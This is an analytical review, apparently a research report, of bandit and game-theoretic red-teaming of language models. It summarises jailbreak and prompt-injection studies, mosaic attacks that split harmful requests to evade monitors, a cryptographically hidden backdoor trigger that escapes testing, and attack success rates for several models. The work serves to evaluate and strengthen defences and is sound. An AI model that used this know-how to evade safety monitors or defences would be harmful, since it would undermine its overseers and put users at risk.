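Attackers who know about attack 3 will use only that attack. Every mixture of the defences then stops 30% of attempts, so the value of the game falls from 0.70 to 0.30. An evaluator who had run a million trials on the first two columns would know those payoffs to within about 0.002 but would have no warning of the fall. If outsiders are instead withholding a listed attack, the evaluator at least knows which column lacks data.

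The regret bounds of Exp3 and Tsallis-INF hold even against unlisted attacks, because neither algorithm keeps track of attacks. But both defences are equally bad against attack 3, so regret is zero and the bounds offer no protection.

Mixing can limit the damage from an attack that beats only one defence. If defence 2 stopped 90% of attempts at attack 3, the old mixture (1/3, 2/3) would still stop 70% of them.

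### What happened to published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their developers had typically tested these defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with weak search methods not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned general search methods to each defence, gave them large budgets and also recruited human red-teamers. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

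The original numbers may well have been accurate for the listed attacks. Those attacks' columns in the payoff matrix had entries close to 1, and the new attacks added a column with entries below 0.1. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit the attacker's computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail but don't measure how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

### Do attackers have a built-in advantage?

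In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders can't keep up because attackers can combine techniques. In their game, an attacker disguises a harmful request with several "skills", such as role-play or metaphor. Twenty skills give 20 disguises if the attacker uses one at a time, but 1,140 if it combines three.

The defender has a fixed budget of c units of effort, and one unit is enough to detect a given harmful aim under one disguise every time. The attacker finds the weakest disguise, so the defender does best to spread its effort evenly. With a single harmful aim and N disguises, the attacker succeeds with probability

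1 − c/N.

With a budget of 10, attacks succeed 50% of the time when they use single skills and 99% of the time when they combine three. If attackers have several aims, the defender should spend its whole budget on the most common one, and the overall attack success rate is even higher.

The formula assumes that effort against one disguise gives no protection against any other. Wu and colleagues also give a general version that allows such transfer. If each unit of effort on one disguise gives every other disguise 1% as much protection, the attacker's success rate drops from 99% to 89%. With 10% transfer, it drops to zero, because the ten units add up to full protection everywhere. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, the conference version of the paper, concludes that attackers can often create far more combinations than defenders can monitor.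 That is surely true, but it gives attackers a decisive advantage only if defences transfer badly. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that many published defences do transfer badly to attacks designed against them.

The formula also counts every undetected request as a full success. In practice, a heavily disguised request may get a less useful answer, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

One proposed defense is deception. The defender answers some harmful requests with harmless, uninformative text, so that attackers believe they have found a weak disguise, and then concentrates its effort on that disguise. The formula then no longer depends on the number of disguises, and a budget of 10 stops every attempt at a single aim. But this works only if attackers believe the false signal. An attacker who can check whether an answer is useful would keep looking.

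### How often a test has to meet the failure

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out when broad testing fails to find an unlisted attack. The model in this analysis behaves safely except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test inputs but a larger share δ of the inputs after deployment. An unlisted jailbreak can fit this description, because few test prompts resemble it but attackers may use only that jailbreak once they know about it.

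Suppose the evaluator draws m test inputs at random. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them is a trigger. The outputs then look exactly like those of a safe model, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart. Let L be the difference between the failure rates on triggers and on other inputs. For at least one of the two models, any estimate of the failure rate after deployment has an expected error of at least

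(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If mε is at most 1/6, this is at least 5δL/24.

For example, suppose attack 3 accounts for one test prompt in a thousand but every prompt after deployment. It succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the other prompts, so L is 0.4. After 150 tests, the bound is 0.086. But an evaluator who can't tell whether the failure rate will be 0.30 or 0.70 can do no better than report 0.50, which is wrong by 0.20 either way, about twice the bound.

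The product mε is the expected number of triggers in the test, and it largely determines whether the evaluator meets one:

| Expected triggers, mε | Tests needed if ε = 0.001 | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 4.6 | 4,600 | 99% |

If no test prompt uses attack 3, ε is zero and the chance stays at zero however long the test runs. Even meeting a trigger may not be enough to detect it. Srivastava assumes that the model's output on a trigger reveals the trigger immediately, but an attack that succeeds 70% of the time instead of 30% would have to appear repeatedly before anyone noticed the difference.

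Choosing each test in light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every new input has the same probability ε of being one, however the evaluator chose it. The chance of finding a trigger in m tests is then at most mε, and for some model the expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This error is tiny, at most 0.00025 when ε = 0.001, because the randomly scattered triggers are on average just as rare after deployment. The theorem therefore shows that an adaptive search can miss a failure, but not that the missed failure matters. Real jailbreaks also aren't scattered at random, and search methods like those of Nasr and colleagues work because attacks that almost succeed help them find ones that do.

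Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a model with a large hidden risk that survives adaptive testing. The model misbehaves only on inputs that contain the solution to a mathematical puzzle. Someone with a secret key can produce such inputs, but the evaluator can't find one in any feasible number of tests. The model could therefore look safe in testing and still misbehave on every input after deployment. The proof requires that the evaluator can't run the puzzle function, and under that condition a long secret password would work just as well. The hidden risk here is a deliberately planted backdoor rather than a weakness nobody knew about. Srivastava notes that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical models behave this way.

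### What access to the model's internals changes

Srivastava also analyses an evaluator with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags triggers. Let γ be the probe's detection rate minus its false alarm rate, like s − f for a judge. To estimate the failure rate after deployment to within e, with probability at least 1 − η, the theorem asks for

18 log(12/η)/(γ²e²)

inputs from deployment and as many from the test distribution. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 62,000 of each. The trigger frequency ε has disappeared from the formula, which would be a real advantage over black-box testing.

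However, the proof contains a mistake. Suppose triggers make up 1% of a sample, and the model fails on all of them and nowhere else. With the 90% probe, the published formula puts the failure rate on triggers at 9% instead of 100%. A correct formula divides by the frequency of triggers, so rare triggers again require more data. The theorem also assumes the evaluator has inputs from deployment. With a reliable judge, about 740 of them would be enough to measure the failure rate directly to the same accuracy, without a probe. And the evaluator can't know how well a probe detects triggers without some triggers to test it on.

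Access to a model's internals helps more when the input is known and the harmful output is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

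One method estimates small probabilities of harmful responses by changing the model's internal activations to make a less safe copy. It samples from the copy and weights each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If half of the copy's responses are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the model's weights, which an outside evaluator may not have, and it doesn't find new inputs.

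### Small average error doesn't mean safety

A monitor can be right about almost every conversation and still stop none of the attacks. *Reflections and Fragments* proves this for mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless. Suppose two fragments are dangerous together, and one test conversation in a thousand contains both. A monitor that calls every conversation safe is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who sends the two fragments succeeds every time. The same construction works for any average error above zero.

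The paper also compares the number of examples needed for average accuracy with the number needed for a worst-case guarantee. Suppose five of 50 possible fragments are harmful together, but nobody knows which five. About 350 randomly drawn, labelled conversations are enough to find a rule that is 95% accurate on similar conversations, with 95% confidence. Identifying the harmful combination with the same confidence takes at least 8,000 tests if each conversation can contain at most ten fragments. Identifying a harmful combination of eight fragments takes at least 11 million.

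A monitor can avoid this search by refusing more. After only 1,000 tests, a monitor guaranteed to catch the harmful five-fragment combination 95% of the time must refuse at least 71% of the harmless ones, on average over the possible targets. These numbers depend heavily on the limit of ten fragments per test conversation. If a conversation could contain 49 of the 50 fragments, the evaluator could leave out one at a time and identify the combination in 50 tests.

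### Describing attacks by their features

Known structure can also extend a regret bound to a very large set of attacks. Ito and colleagues study bilinear games, in which a list of numerical features describes each action. If x is the feature vector of a defence and y that of an attack, the payoff is xᵀAy, where A is now a small matrix of unknown weights. With five features on each side, A has 25 entries, which determine the payoff of every attack whether there are ten attacks or a million.

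Their algorithm Maximin-LinUCB works like Maximin-UCB but estimates the weights instead of each cell separately. With d₁ features for defences and d₂ for attacks, its pure-strategy maximin regret over T trials is at most of order d₁d₂√T log T, regardless of the number of actions. For five features on each side and a million trials, this is about 0.35 per trial on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, ignoring constants. Without features, the bound for 20 defences and a million attacks is about 17 per trial, which is vacuous on this scale.

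Features help an evaluator most in predicting the payoffs of attacks that nobody has tried. In the running example, suppose attack 3's features equal 3/14 of the sum of the features of attacks 1 and 2. The model then predicts a payoff of 3/14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.30 for defence 1 and 3/14 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.30 for defence 2, so the evaluator would learn about the danger without trying attack 3.

This only works if the features are right. Suppose one feature records whether an attack uses images, and all the tested attacks were text only. The data contain no information about that feature's weight, and more text attacks won't add any. Optimism about untested attacks is reasonable when the goal is to limit regret, but a certificate would require worst-case assumptions about any feature the tests didn't vary. The theorems also assume linearity, and whether real jailbreaks have features that satisfy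 this assumption is an empirical question.

### Replacing the list with a generator

An evaluator can use a model to write attacks instead of listing them. The generator becomes one column of the payoff matrix, and each entry in that column is the average probability that a defence stops the generator's attacks. The evaluator can certify this column, like any other, with about 4,800 trials, but the certificate covers only attackers who do no better than the generator.

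*Reflections and Fragments* trained attackers and defenders against each other in conversations of several turns. On held-out requests, an untrained version of the open model Qwen3.6 let through 17% of attacks by an untrained attacker and 29% of attacks by a trained one. With Google's Gemma 4, the rates were 63% and 74%. A certificate based on the untrained attacker would therefore have underestimated the trained attacker's success rate by 12 percentage points for Qwen3.6 and 11 for Gemma 4, even though the defender was the same in each comparison.

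Training also helped defenders on requests they hadn't seen. On AdvBench, a benchmark that wasn't in the training data, training the Qwen defender reduced the untrained attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. This is evidence against the assumption that protection never transfers, although the defender also refused more harmless requests (7.6%, up from 1.9%). On AdvBench requests about drugs, however, the attacker's success rate rose from 6% to 18%.

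A stronger generator makes the certificate more useful but never complete. Even the PSRO loop stops when training finds nothing better, which may only mean the training method has reached its limit.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A generator's average success rate can also be low even if its best prompt is very effective. If one prompt in a thousand always works and the rest never do, the average is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

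For each prompt, they measure the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They find that −log p for the worst prompt tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Since −log p halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving p of about 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values of p in the sample.

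Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quicker to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts were less helpful for choosing between two attack generators on a fixed budget. They picked the better one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

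Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their estimates of the probability of any kind of harmful response. They had a language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request the evaluator had already tested.

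Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. A forecast based on attacks 1 and 2 could predict an unusually effective version of either, but not attack 3. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts continuously from live traffic, which could reveal attack 3, but only after somebody had started using it.

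## What have red-teaming systems built on bandits and games shown?

Red teams already use bandit algorithms to choose attacks, and developers train attackers and defenders against each other. These systems have exposed many weaknesses and made some models harder to attack. But their theoretical guarantees are much weaker than their success rates suggest, and some of the methods have no regret guarantee as implemented.

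### Choosing among a few kinds of attack

*RedTWIZ* describes an entry in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams built safe coding assistants and others attacked them. Its developers first compared four planners, which are rules for choosing the next attack, on three general-purpose models. Each test cycled through seven attacks for 200 conversations, and the planner then chose the attacks for another 200. The round-robin planner kept cycling. Epsilon-greedy used the attack with the best record 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. The other two planners were UCB and Thompson sampling.

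| Attack success rate | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Adaptive choice clearly beat round-robin on Claude. The gains on the other two models are close to what chance could produce in 200 conversations. The gain on Llama may also be smaller than reported, because the published round-robin counts for the seven attacks add up to 164 successes (82%), not the stated total of 156.

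Those counts also give a rough estimate of regret on Llama. Pooled over all four planners, six of the seven attacks succeeded between 80% and 87% of the time, and the seventh 62% of the time. Always using the best attack would have produced about 174 successes in 200 conversations. Round-robin fell about 10 short, and the adaptive planners fell 4 to 6 short. The adaptive planners had little to gain because most of the attacks worked about equally well.

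The developers chose UCB for the competition partly because it kept using a wide range of attacks. Most of that variety comes from the size of its exploration bonus. After the first 200 conversations, each attack had about 29 trials, so the bonus was 2√((log 200)/29), or about 0.85. That is larger than any difference between the attacks' success rates, so UCB was still mostly exploring.

In the second tournament, the UCB planner's success rate ranged from 15.5% to 66% across five competing models. The team didn't run a uniform schedule for comparison, so these results don't show how much the planner contributed. Against one model, the planner used an attack with a 25.2% success rate 111 times and one with a 43.5% success rate only 69 times. It learned from the team's own judges, while the published rates follow Amazon's guidelines, so the judges may have overrated the first attack.

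In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) used a bandit to choose among ten writing styles, such as slang, role play and hypothetical questions. They trained a small add-on to Mistral 7B for each style. The main test used 104 harmful requests and allowed ten attempts at each. With UCB choosing the styles, at least one attempt succeeded for 99% to 100% of the requests on three open models and for 93.3% on GPT-4o. However, the judge looked only for refusal phrases, a method that can count useless answers as successes. On HarmBench, where a trained classifier judged the answers, the success rate with 20 attempts ranged from 70.5% to 95.0% on six open models.

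Most of these successes may have little to do with the bandit. On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing styles uniformly at random succeeded on the first attempt for 55.8% of requests, compared with 58.7% for the epsilon-greedy bandit. If this test also used 104 requests, the difference is three requests. The bandit helped more when the attacker had no special training, raising the rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. Ziakas and colleagues don't report results for uniformly random choice in the ten-attempt tests, which produced their best results.

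They also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses. But on all three OpenAI models tested, the two bandit rules favoured different styles. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang in 45.8% of its attempts, while UCB used it in 7.3% and preferred historical scenarios. For diagnosis, an evaluator would do better to try every style equally often and compare the success rates.

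For both systems, standard theory supports a logarithmic bound on UCB's regret against the best single attack if the target doesn't change. Epsilon-greedy with a constant share of random choices has no such bound, because those choices keep adding the same average loss each round. Neither rule has a guarantee against a defender who responds. *RedTWIZ*'s overall success rate fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third, as the competing teams strengthened their models.

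### Choosing among millions of combinations

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a far larger set of about 672 million possible pairs, drawn from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet. In each trial, their system draws 500 random pairs, and a small neural network predicts how well each would work. A version of Thompson sampling then selects one pair, and a language model turns it into an attack.

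The baseline was WildTeaming, an earlier method that combines requests and tactics at random. Both methods ran for 10,000 trials against each of three models. The adaptive system had a cautious setting, which explored more, and an aggressive one.

| Attack success rate | Random pairs | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
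| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

This is the clearest evidence that adaptive choice can beat random choice. Ten thousand trials cover only about 0.0015% of the pairs, so the network must have learned something that carries over between pairs. The aggressive setting's successful attacks were less varied than the random ones, while the cautious setting's were about as varied. The same judge, Llama Guard 2, supplied the rewards and counted the successes, so the network may have learned partly to exploit the judge's mistakes.

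The system also reached 100% on HarmBench against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B, but it had up to 150 attempts per request. If every random attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of success, 150 attempts would almost always include at least one success. The HarmBench scores are therefore little evidence of the value of adaptive choice.

A separate test used one model as a proxy for another. A network trained aggressively on Llama 3 70B had a 55.5% success rate against Mistral 7B without further training, almost the same as the 56.7% for a network trained on Mistral itself. A network trained on Mistral had a 25.4% success rate against Llama, compared with 45.0% for direct training and 8.8% for random pairs. The proxy was useful in both directions, but training on Mistral, the easier target, lost more than half of the gain from training directly on Llama.

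The published regret bound for the underlying algorithm, Neural Thompson Sampling, doesn't cover this system. Zymet and colleagues list several changes to it, including a simplified measure of uncertainty, only one training step per trial, and a choice limited to 500 random pairs. They also block any pair that has already succeeded, which makes sense for collecting varied attacks but means the usual benchmark of repeating the best attack no longer applies.

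### Old results or new feedback?

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* gives the most direct evidence on how much an evaluator should rely on old data. It compares four ways to order attacks from a fixed library of 30, with five attempts allowed at each harmful request. The simplest follows past success rates, measured on 50 other requests. The second also asks a language model which attacks suit the request and the target. The third starts from the past rates but updates them by Thompson sampling as results come in. The fourth combines the past rates, the language model's advice and the new results.

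The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded against GPT-5.2, first with no added defence and then with each of three defences. Backtranslation tries to infer the hidden request from the model's response, SmoothLLM checks whether an attack survives small changes to its wording, and Llama Guard is a safety classifier.

| | Past rates only | With language model | With feedback | With both |
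|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 77.0% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62.0% | 67.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard | 19.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

Without an added defence, feedback helped little once the scheduler had past rates. A random order succeeded for only 19% of requests, Thompson sampling without past rates for 64%, and past rates alone for 77%. Adding feedback to past rates gained 0.6 points, well within the 2 to 8 points by which Thompson sampling's results varied with the order of the requests.

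Llama Guard made the past success rates much less useful. The attack with the highest past rate dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Feedback and the language model's advice each helped, and together they raised the success rate from 19.0% to 34.6%. The paper tested schedules without past rates only on undefended models, so we can't tell whether the outdated rates still helped against Llama Guard.

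Using feedback also lowered first-attempt success when the old data was good. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attempt succeeded for 92% of requests when attacks were ordered by past success rate, but for 86.2% with Thompson sampling. On Gemma 4 26B, the rate fell from 59% to 49.8%. This is probably because the algorithm gives past rates the weight of only five trials, plus two for smoothing. An attack with a past success rate of 90% therefore starts with an estimate of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so random draws often put a weaker attack first. Giving past rates more weight would reduce this loss but slow the correction after a defence changes.

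The method that combines all three kinds of information did best against Llama Guard, but its formula can permanently exclude an attack. The language model's first choice gets 30 points, its second 29, and so on. Feedback then adds the logarithm of

(1 + past successes)/(1 + past failures).

Over 100 requests, failures can lower an attack's score by at most about 4.6 points. The fifth-ranked attack therefore keeps at least 21.4 points, while an untried attack in tenth place has 21. If the language model never ranks an attack above tenth, the system never tries it, however well it would have worked, so no bound on the rule's regret against the best attack can hold. Thompson sampling doesn't have this problem, although its standard bounds assume one choice per trial and would need adapting to an ordered list of five.

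The language model's advice also uses many tokens. On undefended GPT-5.2, each ranking took about 11,900 tokens, mostly repeated text that the provider could cache. The attacks took about 3,500 under the simplest schedule.

### Training attacker and defender together

The game-based systems also let the defender change. The Red Teaming Game, an early example, uses a solver to look for an approximate equilibrium between attacking and defending language models. As with PSRO, the result covers only the strategies the solver can find.

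Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A safety classifier scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

Their safety theorem shows that a defender at a Nash equilibrium has an expected reward of at least zero on every prompt the attacker could send. They define a safe response as one with a reward of at least zero. The defender could refuse everything for a reward of zero, so the value of the game can't be negative. If some prompt gave the defender a negative expected reward, the attacker could switch to it and push the payoff below the value, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

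The theorem requires a reward model that correctly identifies harm, as well as a safe refusal. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a positive score, the defender can be at equilibrium and still give that answer. The theorem also does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice.

*MAGIC* trains separate attacker and defender models, updating them in turn. Its safety theorem covers every individual response instead of the average. The theorem assumes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A safe fallback is always available with a reward of at least zero, so the best reward for any prompt is at least that high. An optimal defender gives only responses with the best reward, since it could otherwise gain by dropping the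 worse ones. Every response it might give therefore has a reward of at least zero and is safe.

This second proof doesn't involve the attacker, so it would work equally well for a defender trained alone or in a game that isn't zero-sum, such as AdvGame. It shows only that a defender that already responds perfectly to every prompt is safe, if the reward measures safety correctly. Finding such a defender is the hard part, and *MAGIC* describes computing the exact equilibrium as generally intractable for language models.

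The training rewards further complicate the definition of safety. In both systems, the defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmful, and another depending on whether it correctly chose to answer or refuse. If the two amounts are equal, a harmful answer to a request labelled as harmless scores zero, which counts as safe under the theorems' definition. The definition rules this out only if the penalty for harm is larger than the reward for answering.

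### How safe the trained models became

*MAGIC* compares both methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two rows of the table use fixed lists of adversarial prompts. The other rows use attacks that adapt to the model, and the X-Teaming attack runs over several turns.

| Attack success rate | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
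| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Both methods helped against every attack, and MAGIC helped more. But neither trained model is close to the equilibrium described by the theorems, where the attack success rate would be zero in every row if the judge was right. The large improvement on WildGuardTest also deserves some caution, because Qwen3Guard both supplied MAGIC's training rewards and judged that test. The gains were smaller against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which GPT-4o judged, though these were also different kinds of attack.

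Both papers also compared game-based training with simpler ways to train a defender. Liu and colleagues found that self-play did better than training against fixed attacks. On WildJailbreak, training against fixed attacks reduced the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 50.5%, while self-play reduced it to 37.2%. The two methods were about equal on a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

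The corresponding test in *MAGIC* gave a different result. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time after training with the full game-based method, compared with 12.7% after training against a frozen attacker or with no attacker. The simpler methods therefore stopped more attacks, but the full method left the model more useful. It answered 96.8% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 91.6% for the frozen attacker and 49.6% with no attacker.

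There is stronger evidence that a changing defender produces more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. We would expect this from game theory, because an attacker facing a fixed defender loses nothing by always using its most effective attack, while a defender that learns will eventually block that attack.

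### Budgets and missing measurements

The bandit studies are far too small for worst-case theory to be very informative. The table applies the regret bound for the Tsallis-INF algorithm, 4√(KT) + 1 for K attacks and T attempts, to tests the same size as these studies. None of the systems uses Tsallis-INF, but its bound is among the tightest with known constants.

| Study | Attacks | Attempts per target | Bound on successes missed per attempt | Attempts needed for a bound of 0.05 |
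|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RedTWIZ* | 7 | 400 | 0.53 | 45,000 |
| Ziakas and colleagues | 10 | 1,040 | 0.39 | 64,000 |
| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* | 30 | at most 500 | 0.98 | 192,000 |
| Zymet and colleagues | 672 million | 10,000 | vacuous | 4.3 trillion |

Actual losses can be far smaller than the bounds. On Llama, *RedTWIZ*'s counts give an estimate of 4 to 6 missed successes in 200 conversations, or at most 0.03 per attempt, compared with a bound of 0.53. The bound for 672 million attacks assumes the pairs are unrelated, while the neural network succeeded by finding similarities between them.

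The theory doesn't give a number of trials for the game-based systems, because their players are neural networks that keep changing rather than choices from a fixed list. Self-RedTeam trained on 26,000 starting requests and MAGIC on 30,000, while certifying a duality gap of 0.05 in a 20×20 game took about 2.7 million trials with Exp3-IX on both sides. These counts aren't exactly comparable, since one starting request can lead to several attacks and responses.

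A search of the six papers' results found no measurement of regret against the value of a game. The four bandit studies each test a fixed target, so ordinary bandit regret would be enough for them. Ziakas and colleagues define this regret but report only success rates. Other papers may have measured regret against the value of a game. Lanier and colleagues, for example, measured exploitability when they tested Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, but on artificial games and simulated networks.

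*MAGIC* comes closest among the six. It tests attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. This gives a measured payoff matrix, from which an evaluator could compute a saddle point and a value. The paper instead concludes that the game reaches an equilibrium because the success rates stop changing much, but that may only mean that this way of training attackers had stopped finding better attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, which wasn't one of the attackers in the matrix, still succeeded more than half the time against the finished defender.
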